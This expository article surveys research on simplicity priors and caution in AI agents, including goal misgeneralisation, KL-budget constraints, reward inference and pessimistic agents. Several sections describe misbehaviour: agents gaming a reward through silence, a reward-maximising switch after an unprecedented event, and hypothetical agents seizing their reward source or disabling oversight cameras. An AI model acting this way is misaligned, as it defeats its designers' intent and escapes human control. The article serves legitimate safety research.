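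*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues, against the razor, that a simple solution to a problem engineers have failed to solve for decades is more likely to be a shortcut than a discovery. One way to look for shortcuts is to train a small network on the same data. If it solves a problem that should be too hard for it, the data probably contain an easy clue that will be missing later. This test requires someone to know beforehand that the problem is hard, which can't be learned from the training examples.

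The formula also shows why more data sometimes doesn't help at all. If the shortcut makes no more mistakes in training than the right rule, D is the same for both, and the formula favours the shorter rule however large N becomes. More examples of the robot crossing bare floor therefore wouldn't help.

### A simple goal that fitted training

An agent can also learn a goal that fits its training perfectly and is still wrong. In the best-known example, published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was at the far right end of every training level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carry over to the new levels but its behaviour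 serves a different goal from the one its designers intended.

"Get to the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward didn't distinguish between them. The experiment didn't measure the description lengths of the two goals as the network represents them, so it is only a guess that the agent learned the simpler one, although running right does seem simpler than recognising a coin. The failure became much less common when the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels. The formula from Marty and colleagues would predict this, because running to the end then sometimes earns nothing.

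The agent in CoinRun lost some points and harmed nobody, but the same kind of failure would be worrying in a machine that could do damage. If a robot stops or drives erratically on unfamiliar ground, people nearby will notice, but if it keeps avoiding obstacles while heading for the wrong place, it looks as if it is working properly.

In 2025 Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied whether a different training objective could prevent this. They compared training for the highest average reward with training to minimise the worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between the most reward the agent could have got and the reward it did get. If the levels that separate two goals are rare, an agent can pursue the wrong goal and still get a nearly perfect average, but not a nearly perfect worst case. In small grid worlds, agents trained with regret-based methods were less prone to the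 problem, although they didn't always find the right policy. The improvement came from attention to the worst case and didn't require making the agent's behaviour simpler or more complex.

### Drift towards a constant guess

The simplest possible function gives the same output for every input. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues found that networks' outputs often move towards a constant as inputs become unfamiliar. This constant is usually close to the best guess the network could make without using the input. For a classifier, that guess gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training data.

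The researchers tested this on 8 datasets of images and text, with three training objectives. They measured how unfamiliar a set of inputs was by training a separate program to tell it apart from the training data. They then measured how far the network's predictions were from the constant. The predictions were generally closer to the constant when the inputs were more unfamiliar.

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by weights and adds constants called biases. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs line up less well with the weights than familiar ones do, so they produce weaker signals that shrink from layer to layer. By the last layers, the biases account for most of the output, and the biases alone give something close to the best constant guess. They also proved a version of this for a simplified kind of network.

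This becomes a form of caution if the constant guess happens to recommend a safe action. Kang and colleagues arranged for that with a classification task in which the agent could abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer cost 4, and abstaining earned 0. They trained the network to predict the reward for each option and had the agent take the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, naming any one class without looking at the picture is worth

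0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

so the best constant guess is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. As the pictures became less familiar, the predictions moved towards these values and the agent abstained more often.

A standard classifier trained on the same pictures almost never abstained. It had learned to predict the right label, and abstaining is never the right label, so its constant guess gave abstaining no weight. The two agents earned similar rewards on familiar pictures, but the agent that predicted rewards did much better on unfamiliar ones. Its rewards there were fairly close to those of a third agent that the researchers had calibrated on the unfamiliar pictures themselves. Of all the experiments on what networks do by default, this one comes nearest to measuring harm, because a wrong answer lost four times as much reward as a right answer earned, although that loss was only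 a number in a scoring rule.

Predictions don't always drift toward the constant guess. When Kang and colleagues altered images of digits specifically to fool the network, its predictions moved away from that guess. Adding speckled noise to photographs had the same effect on a network that estimated people's ages, though blurring the photographs had produced the usual drift. The network gave higher ages to the speckled faces, and the researchers suspect that it mistook the rough texture for wrinkles. An unfamiliar input that resembles a strong clue can therefore produce a confident mistake.

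The method has a deeper difficulty with the warehouse robot. Suppose a network predicts the reward for crossing and for taking the detour, and has learned from 1,000 safe crossings of bare floor, worth 1 point each, and from detours, worth 0. The best constant guess is then 1 for crossing and 0 for the detour. If the paint makes the network fall back on that guess, the robot drives onto the paint.

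With a penalty of 100 for a fall, the constant guess favours the detour only if more than 1 in 101 of the recorded crossings ended in a fall. Kang and colleagues could easily supply failures because every picture had nine wrong labels. A robot's designers would have to simulate failures or break real robots to record them. Pessimistic training on recorded data instead lowers the estimates for unfamiliar actions directly.

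### Language models that advise doing nothing

Language models show a preference that looks more like caution. In a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave several models 22 realistic dilemmas and compared their answers with those of 285 people in the United States. In some dilemmas, following a rule against doing harm meant giving up the benefits of breaking it. In these, the models usually favoured inaction, and more strongly than the people did. Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from failing to act.

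In a second experiment, however, the researchers changed the wording of the questions, and most models tended to answer "no" whichever way the question was phrased, so their advice could reverse. An adviser to the warehouse robot with the same habit would be useless. If asked "Should the robot cross the paint?", it would say no and the robot would take the detour, but it would also say no if asked "Should the robot take the detour?"

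The researchers then compared models before and after fine-tuning, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and concluded that the biases probably came from that stage. This makes a general preference for simple functions a less likely explanation. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, and a change in fine-tuning could change the result in either direction.

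The study recorded what models recommended in written dilemmas, but it didn't measure whether following their advice would reduce harm. Inaction also harms people in these dilemmas. A robot in an empty aisle can often do nothing safely, but a doctor who does nothing while a patient bleeds puts the patient at risk.

### Rewarding repetitive actions

Designers can also reward an agent for behaving simply. Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, did this for sequences of actions. Walking and running repeat the same few movements, so a record of them compresses well. They replaced the ordinary reward r with

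r − α × ( log π(a|s) + extra bits )

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and α sets how much simplicity counts. The log term is the bonus for randomness in SAC, the algorithm that the agent builds on. "Extra bits" is how much longer the compressed record of recent actions becomes when the agent adds the new one. One version of the agent measured this with a standard file-compression program. The other trained a second network to predict each action from the previous ones, and penalised actions that this network predicted poorly.

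The researchers compared these agents with SAC and one other algorithm on eight simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run. The agent with the compression program learned faster than both in most tasks, often reached a higher final reward, and at worst matched SAC. The agent with the learned predictor did best in two tasks but got only about 75% of the compression agent's reward in the hopping, running and walking tasks. In those tasks it had learned very economical movements, in one case pushing itself along mostly with its left leg while keeping some joints fixed.

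To test robustness, the researchers added random noise to what the agents observed. The agent with the compression program earned the most reward at every level of noise, but much of its lead came from already performing better without noise. Noise reduced its reward to 28% of the noise-free level and SAC's to 30%.

Repetitive behaviour can be expected to be somewhat robust, because the less an agent's actions depend on what it observes, the less a faulty observation can change them. The researchers also ran the priors on their own, using each to generate the rest of an episode after the first 15 actions without any further observations. In the running and walking tasks, the compression program's prior did considerably better than priors that ignore the order of actions. That is impressive for a running figure on flat ground. A warehouse robot that hardly needed to look at the floor would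 cope well with a dusty lens, but it would also be less likely to react to a painted patch.

The penalty can reverse a correct decision. Suppose a fall gives a reward of −50. At the earlier odds, crossing the paint is then worth (16 − 50)/17 = −2. The detour is worth 0, so it is the better choice. But suppose also that the detour's turns add 30 bits to the compressed record of the robot's actions, compared with driving straight on, and that α is 0.1. The detour's value falls to −3, and the robot crosses. Saanum and colleagues measured reward, learning speed and robustness to noise, but none of their tasks included a rare, severe accident that would have shown this effect.

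### Staying close to a habit

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, put the simplicity in a second policy. They were trying to explain why people seem to have both habits and deliberate control, and their agent, which uses what they call minimum description length control, has two networks to match. It maximises

expected reward − λ × [ L(π₀) + L(π|π₀) ]

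The policy π chooses the actions, π₀ is a simpler reference policy, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. L(π₀) is the complexity of the reference policy. The researchers controlled it by adding noise to the weights of the reference policy's network and favouring solutions that tolerate a lot of noise, since a very noisy weight can't carry much information. L(π|π₀) is the KL divergence between the two policies, which penalises the agent for departing from the reference policy. If the reference policy gives the detour a probability of 1 in 1,000, taking it with certainty adds about 10 bits to the divergence.

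This training helped the agent learn new tasks related to those it had already practised. In a maze of rooms, it found the shortest path to new goals after fewer attempts than an agent without the penalty. It also learned a new running task faster. Both results measure generalisation by how quickly the agent adapts, and adapting involves making mistakes.

Another experiment shows what the simpler policy, π₀, had learned. The researchers trained the agent in a maze with two possible goals, one more common than the other, and a cue that indicated which one to visit. The complete agent followed the cue. When the researchers removed the network for π, so that π₀ alone controlled the agent, the agent ignored the cue and went to the more common goal every time. They compare this to people with damage to the front of the brain who set out for an unfamiliar destination but end up at a familiar one.

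This objective keeps the agent near a reference policy, π₀, much as a cautious designer might want. But training shapes π₀ to be simple and useful on average, and nothing in the objective requires it to be safe. The warehouse robot's reference policy would be to drive straight ahead, so the penalty for departing from it would discourage the detour. The same penalty would encourage caution if the designers instead fixed π₀ as a policy that people already trusted.

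### A guarantee for robots in new places

Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues took a route of this kind in PAC-Bayes control, which they developed between 2018 and 2021. The designers first choose P₀, a probability distribution over policies, before looking at the training environments. Training then produces a new distribution P, and the robot draws its policy from P. Each run has a cost between 0 and 1, which might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. After training on N example environments, with confidence 1 − d, the average cost in new environments is at most

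average training cost + √( [ KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/d) ] / 2N )

with the KL divergence here in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The training algorithm minimises this whole expression, so it moves away from P₀ only when the gain in training is large enough to justify the wider margin.

If there are 1,000 environments and 2% of the training runs end in a collision, then with 99% confidence the true collision rate is at most about 10% when P is 5 nats from P₀, and at most about 19% when P is 50 nats away. In both cases, the true rate could be much closer to 2%.

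The researchers applied the method in simulation to obstacle avoidance and grasping, and on a real drone that flew between obstacles. When the cost function counts collisions, the guarantee is directly about harm, which sets this work apart from the experiments on simple action sequences and habits. This difference comes mainly from the choice of cost, since the same formula would guarantee only punctuality if the cost were delivery time.

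The formula also has no term for description length. Designers could penalise complexity by giving short policies the most weight in P₀, or they could give the most weight to policies that drive slowly and keep well away from anything unfamiliar. The guarantee holds in both cases and is tighter for whichever starting point needs less correction.

This form of the bound is still too loose for the painted floor, where a penalty of 100 requires a failure rate below 1 in 101. Even if P stayed within 5 nats of P₀ and training produced no failures, guaranteeing that rate would take about 81,000 training environments. As with the earlier bound, those environments would also have to resemble the warehouses where the robot will work, with painted patches about as common in both.

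## When does a simplicity prior make bad behaviour look plausible?

PAC-Bayes control lets designers start from any behaviour they trust, if they can write it as a probability distribution over policies. Often they can't, because nobody can write out how a careful person drives a truck or answers a customer. Engineers instead train a program to imitate such a person and then keep the agent close to the imitation. Chatbot companies have used this method widely. They train a network to predict human-written text, then train it again for reward, with a penalty for drifting from the original predictor.

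Cohen and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior undermines this kind of caution. The robot on the painted floor took the detour because it still gave a 6% probability to paint giving way. An imitation built with the same prior also gives some probability to the trusted person doing something terrible, and a reward-maximising agent can exploit that probability.

### What the constraint should prevent

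Designers add the constraint because the reward is imperfect. A reward of one point per parcel delivered can favour a robot that drives recklessly, and a cleverer robot could score even more by tampering with the counter. Cohen and colleagues therefore treat nearly maximal reward as a warning sign. They worry about the case where an agent can secure such a reward permanently only by taking control of whatever issues it and stopping people from interfering. A useful constraint has to keep the agent well short of nearly maximal reward.

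A budget limits the total KL divergence between the agent's policy and the imitation over the agent's whole life. If the imitation gives a course of action probability q, following it with certainty uses ln(1/q) nats. A budget of 10 nats therefore allows any course of action that has a probability of at least about 1 in 22,000 under the imitation. If the imitation gives an action zero probability, taking it makes the divergence infinite.

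Some limits on how far an agent's policy can differ from a trusted person's still allow actions that the person would never take. Total variation distance, for example, measures how much probability one policy has moved compared with another, so an agent with a limit of 5% could put 5% of its probability on such an action. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a total variation limit, only the actions that are best for the reward become more likely, even if the imitation is perfect.

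An agent can stay within its KL budget and still do things the person would never do, because the budget limits its divergence from an imitation of the person. Training makes KL(person‖imitation) small, but safety depends on KL(agent‖person), which can still be infinite. Suppose a worker never drives into the loading bay, but the imitation does so on one trip in 1,000. KL(person‖imitation) is then only about 0.0014 bits. If the agent also drives in on one trip in 1,000, it matches the imitation exactly and uses none of its budget, but KL(agent‖person) is infinite because the worker never drives in.

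### A model with one extra rule

One trip in 1,000 might be tolerable, but the main theorem concerns an agent that does the forbidden thing every time. Take any model of the worker, however careful she is. Now write a switching model, which behaves exactly like the original until some unprecedented event E and from then on takes whatever actions earn nearly the most reward. The switching model needs at most Δ more bits than the original, where

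Δ = K(E) + K(reward) + K(target) + d

K is description length. K(reward) is small because "add up the rewards" is a short instruction. The program searches until it finds a policy whose reward meets a target number, and settling for slightly less reward can make that number easier to describe. The constant d covers the code for the search and a few if-statements.

Until E happens, nothing the worker does counts against the extra rule, just as crossing bare floor didn't count against the exception for paint. Every model in the imitation has a switching version, and together these versions hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. Once E happens, they all predict the same reward-maximising policy. The imitation therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that this policy gives it. Taking logarithms,

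KL(reward-maximising policy ‖ imitation) < Δ bits

After a new event, there is a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward and stays within Δ bits of the imitation for the rest of the agent's life. Δ is small when the event and the reward are easy to describe.

Suppose E is the first painted patch and Δ is 20. The imitation then assigns a probability of at least about one in a million to the worker becoming a relentless reward-maximiser at the sight of paint. A robot that drew its actions at random from the imitation might never behave this way, but one that maximises reward with a budget of 20 bits, or about 14 nats, can do so every time. The figure of 20 is invented, and Cohen and colleagues don't calculate Δ for any real system.

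The penalty doesn't grow with time. The agent incurs it when it switches, and afterwards its own behaviour counts as evidence for the models that predicted the switch, so the imitation predicts that behaviour to continue. The agent can also imitate the worker faithfully until E occurs, which leaves the whole allowed penalty for that moment.

The theorem is most worrying for bad behaviour that is simple to specify. If a harmful plan needed 1,000 bits of arbitrary instructions, the same proof would guarantee only that the plan needs a budget of less than about 1,000 bits, so it would not show that an agent with a budget of 20 bits could follow it. The instruction to maximise reward is short, even though following it can produce intricate and harmful actions.

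If designers set the budget below Δ, the theorem would no longer guarantee that such a policy is available to the agent. But the budget covers the agent's whole life, so setting it that low also leaves the agent little room to do better than the worker.

### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of data doesn't appear in the bound, so a longer record of the worker doesn't by itself let designers allow a larger budget, even though it makes the imitation more accurate. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that are unprecedented. Once the robot has watched the worker deal with a painted patch, a painted patch can no longer serve as E, and the next unprecedented event may take more bits to describe.

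However, new events with simple descriptions keep occurring. Suppose the robot counts its steps. Step 1,000,000,000 is unprecedented when it happens, and describing it takes little more than writing the number. Any number up to a billion can be written in about 30 bits, and any number up to a trillion in about 40. A thousand times as much data therefore adds only about 10 bits to such a description, and round numbers can be described in even fewer bits.

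Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. The proof allows the event to occur at any future time, including long after the agent has stopped working, but the estimate of 30 to 40 bits holds even for the next step. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

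The theorem assumes an imitation based on Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run. The small networks that Mingard and colleagues studied favoured simple functions at roughly the rate of a simplicity prior. A similar weakness in real systems is therefore plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it. Cohen and colleagues defend the idealisation as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. They argue that if such reasoning goes wrong here, people should be wary as machine learning systems come closer to it.

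### The teacher who stopped talking

To look for the effect in practice, Cohen and colleagues simulated a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines, and the agent wrote the teacher's. The agent was a single trained layer that adjusted Mixtral's predictions, and its output had to stay close to Mixtral's. For each student reply, the agent earned between 0 and 1 point, based on another program's rating of how positive the reply was. An episode lasted 256 tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model reads and writes.

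The usual method applies a constant penalty for divergence at each token. The researchers had trouble tuning it because the reward outweighed the penalty once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They instead designed a policy with a fixed divergence budget for the whole episode, and trained some agents with 10 nats and others with 20. Over 256 tokens, that averages only about 0.04 or 0.08 nats per token.

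The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. This strategy scores highly because silent exchanges use fewer tokens, so more of them fit in an episode. If a spoken exchange takes 40 tokens and a silent one takes 8, an episode has room for 6 spoken exchanges, worth at most 6 points, or 32 silent ones, worth 16. The agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies.

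As in the proof, an agent used much of its budget on the first few replies, and staying silent after that used little more. The agents with a budget of 10 nats used almost all of it moving towards silence but only partly succeeded.

The researchers also trained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty replies became more frequent with a budget of 20 nats and stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10. Someone watching only the per-token average would have thought the agents were behaving more normally.

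GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Which was better? | Which was more complex or unpredictable? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agents | Mixtral, 84.7% to 15.3% | Mixtral, 71.0% to 29.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agents | Mixtral, 88.7% to 11.3% | Mixtral, 96.0% to 4.0% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat agents | 10-nat agents, 82.3% to 17.7% | 10-nat agents, 85.7% to 14.3% |

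Designers often choose inaction as a fallback, and silence looks like inaction. But silence was the worse behaviour in this conversation, because a student who says "I didn't want to bother you" and gets no answer would probably feel snubbed.

Silence was probably also very different from what people do. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps staying silent after such remarks, though they didn't count the conversations in the training data. If they are right, the 10-nat agents stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but moved much further from the people whose text Mixtral had learned to predict.

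The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows agents using a small budget to push a predictor into a simple pattern that earns a high reward. It doesn't test the claim that reward-maximising policies are themselves simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward. The researchers didn't stage an unprecedented event either. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. Discarding it makes sense for studying agents that optimise well, but leaves few runs for judging how often training ends this way.

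The result fits an earlier finding. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained language models on a simplified copy of a "real" reward. As the models moved further from their starting point, the real reward rose and then fell. Cohen and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of their paper in July 2025, and its abstract still describes current systems as too weak to show the predicted failure precisely, so more capable models would provide a better test. Cohen and colleagues propose preventing the failure with an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, though nobody yet knows how to build a practical one.

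### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Designers could instead have the robot work out what the worker wants. If it knew that she goes round the paint to avoid a fall, it could avoid falls in places where it has never seen her. But a simplicity prior causes problems here too, and this time more data wouldn't fix them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation.

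They write the worker's behaviour as p(R) = π, where R is her reward function, p is her planner, and π is the policy that results. Any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and follows π. The table adds a conformist reading to the three that already fitted the worker's detours:

| Reading | How she plans | What she wants | What a robot that served this goal would do |
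|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Well, with some mistakes | To deliver parcels without falling | Take the detour |
| Indifferent | She follows a fixed routine | Nothing | Anything, since every action scores zero |
| Conformist | She takes the action that pays most now | To do exactly what she does | Copy her, including her mistakes |
| Reversed | She reliably picks badly | Late parcels and falls | Drive into the pit |

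The conformist reading also has a reversed version, in which she dislikes her own routine and always takes the action she likes least.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the odd readings are short by describing how to build them. Given any pair that fits, a short program can apply the planner to the reward and obtain π. Given π, another short program can produce the indifferent pair or either version of the conformist pair. So each of these pairs is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair that fits, where c covers the two conversions. Putting a minus sign on both the reward and the planner reverses the sensible pair, and doing it again restores the original. The two lengths therefore differ by at most c, and either could be the shorter.

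These results hold in any language that can express the conversions briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible pair is much longer than the shortest one, because it has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, for example, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, within and between cultures, about what counts as rational, so the learner would need extra information to choose one standard.

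A reversed goal can look plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger, and she decides to call. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he will. In this hand, her reward under one explanation is the negative of her reward under the other. A friend might work out which is right from her behaviour in other games, but would be relying on assumptions about how people think.

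### Nearly equal lengths are not equal

One reply is that a simplicity prior needs only a small difference in length to rank one pair above another. Armstrong and Mindermann build the odd pairs out of the worker's policy, so those pairs will tend to be slightly longer than the shortest program for that policy. If the shortest program is the sensible pair, because she really does plan to achieve her goals, then the prior ranks the true pair first.

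This reply points to a gap in the arguments for the conjecture. They show that a sensible pair is complex, but the worker's behaviour is complex too. The conjecture depends on the difference in complexity between the two, which nobody has measured.

Suppose the reply is right, with the reversed pair 3 bits longer than the sensible one and the other three odd pairs each 5 bits longer than the sensible one. The sensible pair has a probability of about 82% and the reversed pair about 10%. A minimum description length learner keeps only the sensible pair. A learner that averages the rewards also acts well, because the reversed reward cancels only part of the sensible one and the two conformist rewards cancel each other.

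However, the 10% never shrinks, because the readings predict the same behaviour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, which shares an author with the paper, makes this point about preferences in general.

A difference of a few bits can also favour the wrong pair. Suppose the language has a short expression for "number of falls", and its standard search routine finds the lowest number, as routines in many software libraries do. "Find the route with the fewest falls" is a short and accurate description of the worker. But a learner that treats "number of falls" as her reward will conclude that she wants to fall and plans to get as little of what she wants as possible. The sensible reading needs a minus sign and a search for the highest number. If these take 3 extra bits, the reversed pair is 8 times as probable as the sensible one, and a robot that averages the two rewards, weighted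 by probability, will head for the pit.

The shortest explanation may also be wrong. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of assuming that people are always fully rational, which is simple but known to be false. A commenter on the post describes someone who drinks a lot of coffee. She may want it, or she may prefer to drink less but be unable to wake up without it. A helpful robot would bring her more coffee in the first case and help her cut down in the second.

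This argument, if it works, is less of a problem for Occam's razor in physics than for inferring a person's goals. Anyone can invent a silly theory that matches the known laws of physics. The same post describes one in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. A physicist could use either theory, because all their predictions agree. Two accounts of a person's goals can also agree in all their predictions, but a robot that serves one may act very differently from a robot that serves the other.

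Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that count running time as well as length, but a planner that ignores the reward and follows π runs about as fast as π. Limiting only the reward's length favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is always zero, while limiting only the planner's length favours the conformist pair.

### Careful about the wrong thing

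An agent can't be usefully cautious without some account of what would be bad. In the painted-floor case, the designers supplied that account when they set the penalty for a fall. A robot that infers the penalty for itself may carefully avoid the wrong thing. Under the conformist reading, it would preserve the worker's mistakes as carefully as her good habits, for example by making sure to leave a strap loose if she always forgets to fasten it.

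The silent teacher had a related fault. The constraint measured distance from Mixtral's predictions, and after several empty lines Mixtral predicted more silence. Staying silent therefore used almost none of the budget, while speaking again would have used more, even though silence was the worse behaviour.

Considering the worst case doesn't solve the problem if the robot still considers the reversed goal plausible. Suppose a colleague has fallen into the pit. Pulling him out is worth +50 under the sensible goal and −50 under the reversed one, while doing nothing is worth 0 under both. A robot that judges each action by its worst value will do nothing, because 0 is better than −50.

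If the robot can't rule out any reward function, no policy is safe. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that every policy has at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function.

The learner lacks the assumptions about people that it can't get from observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. The assumption that people rarely try to injure themselves would count heavily against the reversed reading of the worker. But it would still allow some odd readings, such as that she wants nothing in one half of the warehouse and wants only to follow her routine in the other.

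## How does pessimism turn beliefs into caution?

Even if the designers write the reward function themselves, so the robot doesn't have to guess what the worker wants, it still needs a rule for acting on a small probability of disaster. The robot on the painted floor multiplied probabilities by losses, and it took the detour only because someone had set the penalty for a fall high enough. A pessimistic agent instead considers every hypothesis it still takes seriously and chooses the action whose worst outcome under those hypotheses is best.

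Cohen and Hutter designed an idealised agent around this rule and proved that, with high probability, it avoids dangers nobody has described to it. Their proof uses a hypothesis that agrees with all past experience but predicts a change after one new event. Hypotheses of this kind made imitation unsafe under a KL budget, because a reward-maximising agent could exploit them. A pessimistic agent plans as if they might be true, so it avoids the event.

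### Choosing by the worst case

At each step, the agent ranks its world-models by posterior probability. Starting with the most probable, it keeps models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold b, which the designers choose. It then calculates each policy's lowest value across the kept models and picks the policy for which this worst-case value is highest.

An agent that did only this would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter let it hand decisions to a mentor. Before acting, the agent samples one world-model and one mentor-model from its posteriors and calculates the value the mentor would achieve if both were true. If that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

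The margin could, for example, be any number between 0 and 2. Rewards never exceed 1, so when the margin is above 1, the agent won't ask about a possible gain on that step. The margin is occasionally very small, which gives the agent some chance of asking about even a slight improvement.

On the painted floor, "all floor holds" has a probability of 16/17, or 94.1%. If b is 0.95, that hypothesis alone falls short of the threshold, so the robot also keeps the one in which painted patches give way. The worst case for crossing is then a fall, and the worst case for the detour is 0. The robot therefore detours even if the penalty for a fall is only 0.01, although crossing would then be worth about +0.94 on average. If b is 0.90, "all floor holds" is enough, so the robot ignores the danger and crosses, even if the penalty for a fall is a million.

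The robot's choice changes when b passes 16/17, whatever the penalty. This helps designers who can't say how bad an accident would be, but they must choose b precisely. A value slightly below the threshold removes all protection against this danger, and one slightly above it makes the robot avoid paint even when a fall would hardly matter.

Asking the mentor can free the robot from an unnecessary detour. Suppose b is 0.95, the robot looks only one step ahead, and it expects the mentor to walk straight across. Suppose also that the payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as Cohen and Hutter's rewards do. With a penalty of 1, the detour is worth 0.5 and a successful crossing is worth 1, so the robot asks about 24% of the time. With a penalty of 100, the detour is worth 0.99, so the robot asks less than 0.5% of the time. If the mentor does cross and the patch holds, the robot rules out the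 danger and crosses by itself from then on.

### Why the agent respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result covers any event E that has not happened before and that a program can recognise from the history and the latest action. If b is close enough to 1, then with high probability the agent never takes the action that makes E happen for the first time, so either the mentor takes that action or E never happens.

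The proof pairs the true world-model with a second one that makes the same predictions until E happens and predicts zero reward forever after. As with the two hypotheses about paint, the second model's probability stays at a fixed fraction c of the true model's until E happens.

If the agent keeps this second model, any policy whose next action triggers E has a worst-case value of zero. If another policy has a worst-case value above zero, the agent prefers it. If none does, the mentor chooses. Either way, the agent doesn't trigger E itself.

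The agent is certain to keep the second model if its posterior probability is above 1 − b, because the other models can't then add up to b without it. This can fail only if the true model's own probability becomes very low. Misleading evidence can lower it for a while, but a theorem called Doob's inequality limits the risk. If the true model starts with weight w, the chance that its probability ever falls to w/k is at most 1/k. A gambler making fair bets faces a similar limit, since he has at most a 1 in k chance of multiplying his money by k. The probability that the agent ever breaks the precedent is therefore at most

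(1 − b) / (c × w)

Occam's razor determines c. Under a simplicity prior, it is about 2^−Δ, where Δ is the number of extra bits needed to describe E. For an event that needs 20 extra bits, c is about one in a million. If w is 0.5 and the designers want 99% assurance, 1 − b can be at most

0.01 × 0.5 × 2^−20 ≈ 4.8 in a billion

Each further bit halves this figure, so an event that needs 30 extra bits requires about 4.7 in a trillion.

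A weight of 0.5 on the true model is a generous assumption. Cohen and Hutter suggest that the mentor could make the first N choices and the agent could then treat its posterior as a new prior. That raises the true model's weight when its rivals make different predictions about those N steps. It doesn't help against rivals whose predictions differ only after some untested event, because their weight never falls relative to the true model's.

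The designers don't have to define the danger. In a post introducing the agent, Cohen gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead", which nobody knows how to write as a formula. The designers need only an upper limit on how much computation it takes to recognise the event, and a value of b high enough for the event's description length. If b is set to give 99% assurance for 20-bit events, the bound guarantees nothing about 40-bit ones.

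### Good firsts and bad firsts

The proof does not depend on E being harmful. One short world-model predicts zero reward after the first fall into a pit, and another predicts zero reward after the first rescue from one. If no one has yet been rescued from a pit, a sufficiently pessimistic robot will probably leave the first rescue to the mentor.

The same reasoning removes a motive for interference. If no one has ever disabled the warehouse camera, any plan that disables it has a worst-case value of zero from that moment on, so the agent gains nothing, by its own estimate, from disabling the camera as a step towards something else. Pessimism also provides a guarantee that a KL budget measured against an imitation can't. Cohen and Hutter show that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action the mentor would never take, as long as a program in the permitted class can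 recognise such actions.

Delayed harm is harder to cover, because the theorem concerns events that happen as soon as the agent acts. A robot could leave a gate open today and cause a fall next week. The theorem can in principle cover the event "the agent takes an action that will probably lead to a fall", which happens when the agent acts. But that event may take much more computation to recognise than the fall itself, and more bits to describe.

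A coin example shows another limit. The mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 1/2. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half, however close b is to 1. An observer who compares a fair coin with a slightly biased one will eventually become 99% certain that the coin isn't fair. The observer would rarely have become that certain if the mentor had made every choice.

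This result is compatible with the precedent theorem, even though the observer's certainty is itself an unprecedented event, because the mentor can make the final toss. The agent builds up an excess of heads, and the mentor, flipping fairly, happens to toss the last head needed to convince the observer. People may trust a mentor never to cause an accident in situations she would reach herself, but the agent can hand control to her in a situation she would never have reached.

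### What the agent can achieve

The guarantees assume that the true world-model is among those the agent considers and that the mentor's policy is among its mentor-models. They also assume that real rewards stay above some small positive number. Otherwise, the agent might hand control to the mentor too often, but the safety theorem would still hold. The guarantees don't require the agent to see the same situation twice or to be able to recover from its mistakes.

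Under these assumptions, the value of the agent's policy eventually reaches at least the mentor's, while the probability of asking falls to zero. The kept models come to agree with the truth about what the agent does and about what the mentor does when the agent asks, so the worst case is no longer much worse than reality. The theorems don't establish how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter point out that an agent in a completely general environment can't have a guaranteed limit on its total loss, because one early action might lead into a trap.

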